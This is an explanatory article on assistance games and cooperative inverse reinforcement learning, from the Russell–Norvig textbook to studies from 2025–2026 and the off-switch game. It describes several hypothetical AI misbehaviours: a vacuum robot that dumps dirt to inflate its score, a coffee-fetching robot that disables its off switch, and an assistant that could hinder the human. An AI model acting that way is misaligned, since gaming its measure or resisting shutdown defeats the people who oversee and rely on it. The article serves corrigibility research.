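# Assistance games in the textbook "Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach" and in university teaching

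## The textbook and its definition of AI before 2016

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a person and a machine both pursue the person's goal, which only the person knows at the start. The machine has to work out the goal, mainly from what the person does. A group at the University of California, Berkeley published the first version in 2016, and the model has been in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard university textbook on AI, since 2020. Earlier editions taught AI as building machines whose goal someone else specifies. The assistance game changes that one assumption and keeps nearly everything else, so most of what a reader needs to understand it is in the older editions.

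Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, wrote the book with Peter Norvig, who was director of research at Google when the third edition came out. The four editions date from 1995, 2003, 2009 and 2020. The book surveys the whole field, and in the preface to the third edition Russell and Norvig (2009) say they aim to fit the field into a common framework, with the "intelligent agent" as its main unifying theme. That edition has 27 chapters, each good for about a week of lectures, so a teacher with one semester has to choose among them.

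### The rational agent

The book defines an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them, such as a robot with cameras and motors or a program that reads keystrokes and writes files. A performance measure evaluates how well an agent acts by scoring the sequence of states its actions bring about in the world. The third edition's second chapter, Russell and Norvig's *Intelligent Agents* (2009), defines a rational agent as one that always selects the action with the highest expected score, given everything it has perceived so far and any knowledge its designer built in.

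In the textbook, the measure of an agent's performance comes from outside the agent. Russell and Norvig (1995), in the first edition's *Intelligent Agents*, insisted on a measure "imposed by some authority", because an agent that graded itself might decide that it had done well. By 2009 they had the designer devise a measure to suit the task. In a learning agent, a component called the critic compares results with a performance standard, which they require to stay fixed and out of the agent's reach. Their example is an automated taxi that swings left across three lanes of traffic. The critic registers the shocking language of the other drivers, and the taxi forms a rule against the manoeuvre. The drivers' reaction is evidence of how the turn scored, but not of what the standard should be.

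Many agents carry a copy of the score inside them, as a utility function. This function attaches a number to every outcome, higher for better ones. When an action *a* can lead to several outcomes *s*, the agent weights each number by its probability and adds them up:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) · U(*s*)

Suppose the taxi can take a highway, which is fast nine times in ten and jammed otherwise, or a slow but reliable back road. The designer scores a fast trip at 10, a jam at 0 and the back road at 8. The highway is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, so the taxi takes it. If the designer instead scores a jam at −20, because the passenger would miss a flight, the highway is worth only 7 and the taxi takes the back road, even though the roads and the probabilities are the same.

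Russell later called this arrangement the standard model. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), an extract from his book *Human Compatible* published in IEEE Spectrum, he defines it as the model of AI that "requires machines to pursue a fixed objective specified by humans". Its weak point is visible in the third edition, where Russell and Norvig wrote that an agent that maximises its utility function will be rational by the external measure if the function and the measure agree. They did not ask in that passage what happens when the external measure is a poor account of what people want. Russell came to call the problem of matching a machine's objective to what people want the value alignment problem.

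### The vacuum cleaner that makes its own dirt

The early editions warned about badly chosen performance measures, using the example of a robot vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. The robot can move left, move right or suck up dirt. If its performance measure is the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift, Russell and Norvig point out, a rational agent can maximise its score by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it all on the floor and cleaning it up again.

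The two measures rank an honest cleaner and a cheating one in opposite order. Suppose that both squares start dirty, that the agent can dump dirt as well as suck it up, and that it runs for 1,000 time steps, the "lifetime" Russell and Norvig use elsewhere in the chapter. Under the dirt measure, an honest cleaner earns 2 points and then has nothing left to do, while an agent that stays on square A and alternates between sucking and dumping earns 500. Under the measure Russell and Norvig recommend, one point for each clean square at each step, the honest cleaner earns 1,998 of a possible 2,000 points, because it needs three steps to get both squares clean, and the dumper earns 500.

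In a footnote in the 1995 edition, Russell and Norvig warned people who set performance measures that "you often get what you ask for". Their example was a clever agent that is scored on how much dirt it cleans up and so brings in a load of dirt each morning. By 2009 the warning was in the main text, with a rule of thumb that designers should score the state of the world they want and leave the agent to work out how to achieve it. Russell and Norvig conceded that even a clean floor is not a simple notion, because an agent that does a mediocre job all day can reach the same average cleanliness as one that cleans furiously and takes long breaks. They left the reader to decide which is better.

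The older editions discussed badly chosen objectives, but they treated them as design mistakes to be fixed with a better performance measure. The agent still maximises whatever measure it is given, so by the book's definition the dumping robot is perfectly rational.

### Beliefs, decision processes and inferred rewards

The standard model allows for a great deal of uncertainty, but only about the world. Assistance games are built from the tools the book uses to handle that uncertainty.

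The basic one is Bayes' rule. A prior belief is the probability that an agent assigns to a hypothesis *h* before it sees some evidence *e*, and the posterior belief is the probability it assigns afterwards:

P(*h* | *e*) = P(*e* | *h*) · P(*h*) / P(*e*)

Suppose 30% of the taxi's passengers are in a hurry. Hurried passengers ask for the highway 90% of the time, and the others ask for it 30% of the time. If a passenger asks for the highway, the probability that they are in a hurry is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.21), or about 56%.

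A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of a whole chain of decisions. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state, and a table of probabilities for the next state given the present state and action. "Markov" means that the present state is enough: how the agent got there makes no difference to what comes next. Usually there is also a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The vacuum world is an MDP with eight states (two positions for the robot, times clean or dirty for each square), and the reward can be the number of clean squares. A solution is a policy, a rule that picks an action in every state. The value V of a state under the best policy is the reward there plus the discounted value of wherever the best action leads:

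V(*s*) = R(*s*) + γ · max over *a* of Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) · V(*s′*)

The designer writes R.

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent cannot see the state directly. It receives observations that depend on the state, and it keeps a probability for each state it might be in. Russell and Norvig describe a vacuum robot that has lost its location sensor and can tell only whether the square beneath it is dirty. If it follows a rule such as "when the square is clean, go left" and starts on A, the left square, it will bump against the wall forever. A robot that tracks its probabilities can avoid this. It begins with a probability of one half for each square and moves left once. It must now be on A, whichever square it started on, so it can clean both squares in order. The hidden part of the state can also be something other than a physical fact like location, such as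 whether a passenger is in a hurry or what the passenger likes.

Russell suggested in the abstract of his invited paper *Uncertain Learning Agents* that AI had only recently begun to take partial observability seriously. The first major change listed in the preface to the third edition is a stronger emphasis on partially observable and unpredictable environments. The performance measure was still among the things the agent has from the start.

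In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine learns how to act from the rewards it receives, whereas in inverse reinforcement learning it infers the rewards by watching somebody act. Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998 in a three-page conference paper, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) then defined it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. For example, if a cab driver takes a long highway every day instead of a short road through town, an observer who knows the map and the traffic can conclude that the driver puts time above distance.

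The driver may also just dislike traffic lights. Behaviour is usually consistent with more than one reward, and a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since it makes every policy equally good. Ng and Russell therefore first characterised all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal, then gave algorithms for choosing among them. Later methods make a further assumption about the person. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat an expert as maximising a weighted sum of known features, and they cite driving as a task whose exact trade-offs are hard to write down. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the version they call the most popular today. It models the expert as more likely to take better actions, which allows for some mistakes.

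In 2000, Ng and Russell named two uses for the mathematics of inferring what someone wants: learning a skill from a demonstrator and finding out what reward a natural system is maximising. Neither use concerns dangerous machines, and Russell based a safety argument on this mathematics only much later.

### Long-term risk in the third edition

The 2009 edition mentions the danger of advanced AI near the beginning and discusses it near the end. In one sentence of chapter 1, reproduced in the forum post *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook* (2011), Russell and Norvig call it "also a concern" to guarantee that what people build is Friendly AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for AI that has no desire to harm humans. They refer the reader to chapter 26, on philosophy, where section 26.3 lists six risks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, was pleased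 with the attention. According to its *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013), five of the risks get a paragraph or two each: lost jobs, too much or too little leisure, a lost sense of being unique, harmful uses and lost accountability. The sixth, that the success of AI might mean the end of the human race, gets three and a half pages.

In those pages Russell and Norvig ask whether AI is riskier than ordinary software, and name three ways it might be. A system may misjudge the state of the world, as when a missile defence system detects an attack that is not happening and launches a counterattack. A system may also have the wrong utility function. If told to minimise human suffering, for example, it could reason that humans will always find a way to suffer and that the best course is to have no humans. Finally, a system that learns may develop into something its designers did not intend.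 Russell and Norvig call this last risk the most serious, and support their view with the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion".

The book treats a mistaken objective as one of three hazards, and not the worst, though Russell would later put it at the centre of the whole subject. Its proposals also differ from his later ones. Russell and Norvig reject a "static utility function" because morals change. They argue that a powerful agent built in 1800 with the morals of the day would now be fighting to bring back slavery. They want a utility function that can evolve under checks and balances while remaining friendly. They do not suggest that the machine should be unsure of what people want now.

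Much of the rest is a survey of other people's opinions. Yudkowsky describes how to design a friendly machine, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro says that even a chess program could be a threat, and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, imagines a program that seizes the Earth's resources to prove a theorem. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach (4th edition) on the Alignment Problem* (2020), contrasts this approach with the fourth edition, in which Russell and Norvig make the case in their own voice. The position of the discussion also mattered, because a class that takes the chapters in order and stops after one semester never gets to chapter 26.

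### Russell's change of position, 2013 to 2016

Russell writes in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the first edition ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which pointed to good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusion. By the time of the third edition, he writes, many people were taking the bad outcomes seriously, but most of them were outside AI research. By 2013 he was convinced that the question belonged in the mainstream of the field and was possibly the most important one facing humanity.

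This is a recollection from six years later, but it is consistent with the record from 2013. That year Russell organised a panel on the impacts of AI at IJCAI, one of the field's main conferences, as MIRI reported. In November he gave a talk at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London, where he ranked the arrival of superintelligent AI above immortality and faster-than-light travel as the biggest event in the future of humanity. He repeated the claim in the *Huffington Post* in April 2014, in a review of the film *Transcendence* written with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. From then on, Russell writes, he was publicly committed to the view that his own field posed a potential risk to his own species.

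Russell's complaint about the field's agenda was more specific than a general alarm about superintelligence. The title of a 2014 LessWrong post summarized his view that the value alignment problem must be an "intrinsic part" of AI's mainstream agenda. By 2016 he had also diagnosed what the field was doing wrong. In *AI: The Story So Far*, the slides for a talk at a colloquium series on robust and beneficial AI, he wrote that AI, economics, statistics, operations research and control theory "all assume utility to be exogenously specified", meaning supplied from outside. The slides also included a 1960 remark by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really desire, and the example of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

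Chapter 2 of his own textbook rests on the assumption he was attacking, and on one of the closing slides he asked whether it is possible to "change the way AI defines itself". He proposed a machine whose only objective is to realise human values. The machine is uncertain at first what those values are, and it treats human behaviour as the best source of information about them. It would learn them through inverse reinforcement learning, to which he added a two-player game between a human who knows the value function and a robot that does not.

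## The first assistance game, 2016

Russell's 2016 slides only sketched this two-player game. The same year, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which he wrote with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, defined it exactly. They called the game "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning", or CIRL, but researchers now usually call it an assistance game.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" begins with two faults in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The first is that a robot that watches somebody make coffee in the morning will infer that coffee is rewarding, and if it adopts the reward function it has inferred, it will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the objective of maximising the human's reward and having it use what it learns only to do that better.

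The other fault is harder to fix. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the robot only watches and that the human is an expert who acts as if unobserved. But making coffee quickly is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps and show where the spare supplies are, and a good pupil would ask what a button does or make a few bad cups under supervision. The standard theory doesn't model this kind of teaching and learning.

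### The definition

A later paper from the same group illustrates the definition with a cooking task. A human and a robot prepare a meal from bread, meat and tomatoes. The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes), and she cannot tell the robot which. At each step, the human and the robot each prepare one unit of an ingredient or do nothing.

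Formally, an assistance game is a list of elements, M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩, where H stands for the human and R, as a superscript, for the robot:

| Element | Meaning | In the cooking task |
|---|---|---|
| S | the states of the world | how much of each ingredient the pair has prepared |
| Aᴴ | the human's actions | bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing |
| Aᴿ | the robot's actions | the same four |
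| T(*s′* \| *s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ) | the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | the amounts go up by whatever the two prepared |
| Θ | the possible values of the preference parameter θ | sandwich, soup |
| R(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ) | the reward, which depends on θ | 1 if they make the recipe θ stands for, otherwise 0 |
| P₀(*s*, θ) | the probability of each starting state and each θ | nothing prepared yet, each recipe equally likely |
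| γ | the discount factor, from 0 to 1 | how much less a later meal counts |

The game starts with a random draw of the first state and θ from P₀. The human sees θ and the robot does not, but both know P₀. At every step, both players see the state, choose their actions, see each other's actions and receive the same reward. The robot's policy can use all the states and actions so far, and the human's policy can also use θ. The robot's policy cannot use the rewards. If it could, the robot might work out θ without paying any attention to the human.

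The game is the Markov decision process of the older textbook with a second player and an unknown parameter in the reward function. The reward is still fixed for the whole game, but the designer only has to supply a set of candidate reward functions and a prior over them, instead of writing one out in full.

Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without a separate reward for either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with the principal–agent problem in economics, where an employer designs incentives for an employee with her own desires. They argue that a machine has no such desires, so misalignment comes entirely from missing information, since people could program in the right reward function if they could write it down.

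The idea of a helper that has to work out a person's goal is older than the 2016 game. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) described a "hidden-goal MDP", a partially observable decision process in which the hidden part of the state is the goal of the person being helped. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat it as a special case of their own model in which θ is a goal state. In the earlier model the human is part of the environment and follows a fixed policy, whereas in the 2016 game she chooses her policy, so she can choose an action because of what the robot will learn from it. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, credit both groups with introducing assistance games.

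The 2016 definition covers one human and one robot. Games with many humans came later, as did the off-switch game, which applies the same idea to a machine that can stop a person from turning it off.

### From two players to one

Solving the game means finding the pair of policies with the highest expected reward. This looks very hard at first, because the human's best action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the robot's best interpretation depends on how the human chooses it. Games in which teammates act on partly private information are called decentralised POMDPs. Each player may have to reason about everything the others might have seen, and the general algorithms take doubly exponential time, roughly 2 to the power of 2ⁿ for a problem of size n.

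Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simplify the problem with a technique from control theory. They introduce an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see, which is the state and the past actions. At each step the coordinator gives each player a rule that turns that player's private information into an action. In most team problems the private information is a growing history of observations, so the rules are enormous. In an assistance game the only private information is θ, which the human sees at the start and which never changes. The robot has no private information, so its rule is just an action. The human's rule is a short table, such as "bread if you want a sandwich, tomatoes if you want soup".

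The coordinator is a single decision-maker solving an ordinary POMDP. The POMDP's hidden state is the pair (*s*, θ), so the number of states is |S| · |Θ|, or twice the number of world states in the two-recipe kitchen. Each action combines a table for the human with an action for the robot, and each observation is what the human then does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that for any pair of policies in the game, some coordinator policy earns the same total reward. The coordinator's best policy therefore gives the best pair of policies.

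In a POMDP, an agent loses nothing by replacing its history with a probability for each state it might be in, as the vacuum robot without a location sensor did. The coordinator can see the world state, so it is uncertain only about θ. It has also seen exactly what the robot has seen, so the two have the same belief. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends on the past only through the current state and the robot's belief about θ, though the human's action also depends on θ itself. In the kitchen, the belief is one number, the probability of soup. Without this result, the robot might need a separate instruction for every possible history. With four actions each, there are 16¹⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, sequences of ten joint moves.

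The belief changes by Bayes' rule. If *b*(θ) is the robot's belief before the human acts and *b′*(θ) its belief afterwards, then

*b′*(θ) ∝ *b*(θ) · P(*a*ᴴ | *s*, *b*, θ)

where the last factor is the probability that a human with preference θ would do what she did. Suppose the robot starts at one half for each recipe and sees the human prepare bread. Under the rule "bread for a sandwich, tomatoes for soup", the robot is now certain that she wants a sandwich. Under the rule "bread either way", it has learned nothing. An action has no fixed meaning of its own, and this is why the robot needs a model of how the human chooses as well as a record of what she did.

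The human also has to keep track of the robot's belief, because it determines what the robot will do next. If the robot is already sure about the soup, she can get on with cooking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out a limitation. The coordinator is imaginary, and the optimal pair of policies is the best the human and the robot could do if they agreed on their policies before the human learned θ. Nobody can program a human to follow her half of the plan. They left open how two independent players would arrive at compatible policies, and later work returned to the problem.

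### Why an expert demonstration is a poor lesson

Robots often learn as apprentices, with a person demonstrating a task that the robot then does alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this as an assistance game with a learning phase, in which the two take turns, and a deployment phase, in which only the robot acts. They prove that in deployment, when the robot can learn nothing more, it should act as though θ were equal to its average under the robot's belief. The robot's performance therefore depends on how close the demonstration has brought that average to the true θ.

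An expert demonstrator maximises her own reward during the demonstration. The best way to learn from such a person is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, followed by acting on the average. But a human who knows that the robot learns this way can often do better than an expert demonstration. She can give up some reward now in order to reveal more about θ, and the robot, working from a better estimate, will more than make up the loss. In symbols, if πᴱ is the expert's policy and **br**(π) is the best response to a policy π, there are games in which

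**br**(**br**(πᴱ)) ≠ πᴱ

The proof uses one small game about making paperclips and staples, which later appeared in the textbook. It shows that expert demonstration is sometimes a mistake, but not how often it is a mistake or how much that matters.

The same paper tested this in a simulated grid world. Each square's reward depended on its distance from a few known points, and θ set the value of each point, positive or negative. In the first half of each game, a simulated human steered a robot around the grid. In the second half, the robot started from a random square and steered itself. It learned by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the version that allows for some mistakes by the expert.

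Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two simulated humans. One gave expert demonstrations. The other chose a path τ by the rule

maximise φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) adds up the features of the squares along the path, so the first term is the reward the human collects. φ_θ is the feature total the robot would expect, on average, from someone with preferences θ, and the second term penalises a path whose total differs from it. The number η sets how much the human cares about being understood. In one example with two areas of high reward, the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, and the robot learned little besides where the maximum was. The human who was teaching visited both areas, and the robot learned the rewards much more accurately.

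They drew 500 random values of θ for games with three features and games with ten, and tested both humans on each. They mainly measured regret, the reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate instead of the true θ, and also used two measures of how far the estimate was from the truth. The teaching human did better on all three (F > 962, p < 0.0001 for each). These differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, but the F statistic doesn't directly measure their size. The gap on the two measures of the estimate was wider with three features, which they attributed to the smaller problem being easier to teach.

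In a second test they varied how competent the robot assumed the human to be. Regret was lowest when the robot assumed an intermediate level of competence. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from watching the human. If it expects perfect behaviour, many values of θ lead to the same path, so the human cannot signal which one is hers.

These experiments used algorithms in place of humans, and the algorithm acting as the teacher knew exactly how the robot would learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to depart from expert demonstrations, but did not test this on people.

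In the kitchen example from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018), the robot also expects to be taught. It begins by preparing meat. A human who ignores the robot might prepare any ingredient if she wants soup, and either meat or bread if she wants a sandwich. If she picks at random among these and the robot sees her prepare bread, the probability that she wants a sandwich rises only from 0.5 to (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6. In the optimal solution to the game, she prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would waste a move if she were cooking alone, but here it lets the robot infer that she wants a sandwich.

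In their tests with three ingredients, the optimal pair always made the right meal, while the pair built on inverse reinforcement learning failed up to half the time. Most of the benefit depended on whether the simulated human taught. When she did, the pair succeeded more than 90% of the time, averaged over the different models of the human used to train the robot, even when she made random errors. When she cooked as if alone, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was rational and 40% if she was not. Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study with real people, found some signs that they do teach, and called it very preliminary.

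### Are these games too hard to solve?

The reduction makes the problem easier, but it is still hard. In *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, Fern and Tadepalli had shown that choosing the best action in a hidden-goal MDP is PSPACE-complete, even when every action has a predictable result. This makes it at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, and the hidden-goal MDP is the simpler model, with a human who does not adapt.

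The coordinator adds a difficulty because it has to choose among all the tables it could hand the human. With |Aᴴ| actions and |Θ| possible preferences, there are |Aᴴ| to the power |Θ| tables. If the human has three actions, there are 27 tables for three recipes, 729 for six and about 3.5 billion for twenty.

Malik and colleagues removed the tables. Their argument is that the human knows everything, including θ. Once the planner has fixed what the robot will do now and how it will respond to each human action, it can work out the human's best action for each θ directly, and has no reason to consider tables in which she does something worse. A robot plan σ consists of an action *a*ᴿ and a function *v* that gives the plan to follow after each human action. If α_σ(*s*) is the value of plan σ in state *s*, where *s* now includes θ, the new update is

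α_σ(*s*) = R(*s*) + γ · max over *a*ᴴ of Σ T(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ, *s′*) · α_{*v*(*a*ᴴ)}(*s′*)

This is the value equation for an MDP with the maximum taken over the human's actions. The planner then searches over the robot's actions alone, and Malik and colleagues prove that it still finds the optimal policy. The savings were very large. With two ingredients, the planning times were:

| Recipes | Standard method | Malik and colleagues |
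|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

The change also relaxed the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. Instead of assuming that she always chooses the action with the highest value, the planner can use any rule that calculates the probability of each action from its value to her. A common rule makes the probability proportional to exp(β · Q), where Q is the action's value and a higher β means fewer mistakes. With approximate solvers, the method handled a kitchen problem with about 10¹⁰ states, though Malik and colleagues said they were still far from the continuous, high-dimensional real world.

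Others have used approximations. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested an assistant that keeps a probability for each goal and takes the action with the lowest expected cost across all of them. When the quickest route to the most likely goal would put another likely goal out of reach, this assistant keeps both reachable. But it acts confidently even when it is very unsure, and it failed on a puzzle where the goal inference was wrong. An assistant that picked one goal at random from its beliefs sometimes helped on that puzzle.

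The difficulty returns with richer models of people. *More Than Irrational* (2025) concerns people with biased beliefs, so the assistant has to estimate their state of mind as well as their preferences. Standard planning and learning algorithms often work poorly in the resulting space of beliefs.

### A building game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

Until 2025, almost all the evidence on assistance games came from toy problems. Laidlaw and colleagues say that researchers had largely dismissed assistance games for complex settings because planning under uncertainty about the reward is intractable and the assistant needs a good model of how people behave. Their experiment has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier ones had fewer than 20.

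Their game takes place in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. A human has to build a particular house on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, using ten block types, counting air. Only she can see the plan. The pair gains a point for each block that brings the building closer to the plan and loses a point for each wrong one. The assistant has over 20,000 possible actions. It can help with some jobs, such as digging the foundation, while knowing very little about the house, but decorating requires quite specific knowledge.

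Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did badly. The shared score depends on the human's actions as well as the assistant's, so it is a noisy measure of whether the assistant is helping. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks are wrong, and the clearest thing it can learn is to stop placing them. Laidlaw and colleagues tried several fixes, including rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, but they warned that this change could be dangerous because such an assistant may gain by keeping the human from building.

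The AssistanceZero algorithm separates guessing the human's goal from acting on the guess. It extends AlphaZero, which learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. AlphaZero's search requires the score and the next position after each move. An assistant has neither, because both depend on the human's hidden goal. The AssistanceZero network therefore also predicts which block belongs on each square and what the human will do next, and the search uses those predictions.

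In tests with a simulated human on 1,000 houses not seen in training, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of PPO. The human's placing and breaking of blocks fell from 200 actions to 158, and the pair finished more of the house than the human did alone.

Designing the simulated human took as much care as designing the assistant. Models that assume people choose nearly optimal actions built houses much faster than real people do and predicted people's actions poorly. Predictions were good from models that only copied recorded play, but these models built too slowly. The best model combined the two approaches, and Laidlaw and colleagues trained it on 18 recorded sessions with five people.

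They then compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained more like a commercial AI assistant, first to predict what a human builder would do and then to imitate an expert human helper. With the better simulated human, the imitating assistant built 3% of the house and AssistanceZero built 26%. They also ran a study in which 16 real people each built the same house under every condition. Participants rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and an expert human helper's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than on their own. Several were impressed that after they broke one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero removed the other wrong blocks.

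This is the best evidence so far that assistance games work outside very small examples, but the comparison somewhat favours the assistance game. The imitator learned to help from only nine recorded sessions. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not compare against the full version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of training chatbots on people's judgements of their answers, because it did not fit the game well. They held the human's policy fixed and solved for the assistant's best reply, which is easier than solving the 2016 game, in which the human plans around what the robot will learn. They suggested, as future work, that chatbots could be trained in the same way, with messages as the moves and a second model judging whether the user's task was done.

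### Two results from 2026

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, asked what can be guaranteed when a human and an assistant start without shared conventions. They studied a short game played many times. In each round the human sees her current preference and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Her preference can change from round to round, but not in response to how the game is played.

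A joint policy here has two parts: what the human does for each preference, and how the assistant replies to each human action. With ten preferences and ten actions each there are 10²⁰ of them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measured success by "assistance regret", the gap between what the pair earned over T rounds and what the best fixed joint policy would have earned. For a share α of that best total, it is

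α · (best total reward) − (actual total reward)

Their algorithms run in reasonable time. For α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, the gap grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average gap per round shrinks towards zero. If the players agree in advance on a code that lets the human signal a change of plan through her actions, the gap grows only as √T, which is close to the best possible.

The figure of 63% comes from diminishing returns. The assistant's policy is a list of replies, one for each human action, and the human picks whichever entry suits her preference that day. The more good entries the list already has, the less a new one helps. Mathematicians call this property submodularity, and efficient algorithms for submodular problems can typically get within a factor of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best answer. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can keep the gap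 small for a larger share unless RP = NP. That would mean fast randomised algorithms exist for a huge range of problems thought to be hard, which few computer scientists expect.

The guarantee holds only if the human runs her half of the algorithm, which involves changing her strategy rarely enough for the assistant to keep up, and the assistant sees the reward after every round, unlike the robot in the 2016 game. Each round is a single exchange, so the result does not cover a long task with one fixed preference. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave that case as an open problem.

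Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, instead looked for games that are easy to solve exactly. In their example, a human and a robot are building one of two Tetris shapes and have already stacked two blocks. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The human moves first, and each correct block earns a point while each wrong one loses a point.

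Suppose the human wants the wide shape, but the robot assigns that only a 20% probability. She puts a block at the side. A robot using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that anyone who wants the wide shape would certainly do this, and that someone who wants the tall one would do it half the time. Its probability for the wide shape rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third, so it puts the next block on top and builds the wrong shape. If she had put her block on top, the robot would have taken that as proof that she wanted the tall shape. Either way she gets the tall shape, and assuming that she is more rational does not help.

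The solution is for each player to think a little further about the other. A human who wants the tall shape can place either block first, but starting at the top makes her goal clearer to the robot. If she wants the wide shape, she does better to start at the side. A robot that works this out will take a block at the side as a sure sign that she wants the wide shape, and will put its own block beside it. The pair loses no points by signalling this way, since it still earns the full two points whichever block she places first.

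Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a game "action-separable" when every goal has its own signal in this way and the human loses nothing by signalling. They prove that in such games one round of this reasoning gives an optimal solution for the whole game. Their algorithm checks whether a game is action-separable, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of goals and the number of actions each player has. They describe the resulting robot as corrigible, meaning that the human can always steer it to the goal she wants.

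Many games will not meet the proof's conditions. If one action is the best signal for two different goals, the robot remains partly uncertain, and the paper leaves that case to later work. The proof also assumes that both players reason perfectly, and the tests were calculations on the block example, without human participants. Some researchers object that a robot that expects to be taught may misread a person who is not teaching. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot still responds more to what people do than one that takes their actions at face value, so people have more control over the outcome.

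## The off-switch argument from 2016 to 2026

In the games described so far, a person wants a robot's help. The off-switch game applies the same model to a person who may want to stop the robot. Suppose a robot's only objective is to fetch coffee. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If there is a 5% chance that somebody will switch the robot off on the way, and nothing else can go wrong, disabling the switch raises its chance of success from 95% to 100%. A robot that maximises expected utility will therefore disable the switch if doing so has no drawbacks, even though nobody gave it an instinct for self-preservation.

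Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 radio talk that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Omohundro argued in 2008 that a machine will tend to protect itself whatever its goal. In 2015 Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues used the word "corrigible" for a machine that tolerates or assists outside correction, including attempts to turn it off. They looked for a way to adjust a given utility function so that the machine would accept shutdown and otherwise behave as before. The best they could find was a machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

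In *The Off Switch*, a set of workshop slides, Hadfield-Menell explains why it is hard to give a robot a useful off switch. A person builds an off switch because she does not know in advance whether she will want to use it. But a fixed reward function already ranks "on" and "off". If "on" ranks higher, the robot disables the switch, and if "off" ranks higher, it shuts itself down and is useless.

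### The game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) removes the fixed reward. The same four researchers defined the assistance game, and this paper appeared in the 2017 IJCAI proceedings. In the game, a robot is considering a single action that is worth some number U to the human, positive if it helps her and negative if it harms her. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it, so U has the same role as θ in the general model. As before, the two share a payoff.

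The robot moves first. It can act at once, which means bypassing the human, or it can switch itself off. It can also tell her what it proposes to do and wait, in which case she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The payoffs are:

| Robot's move | If she would press the switch | If she would not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 0 | U |

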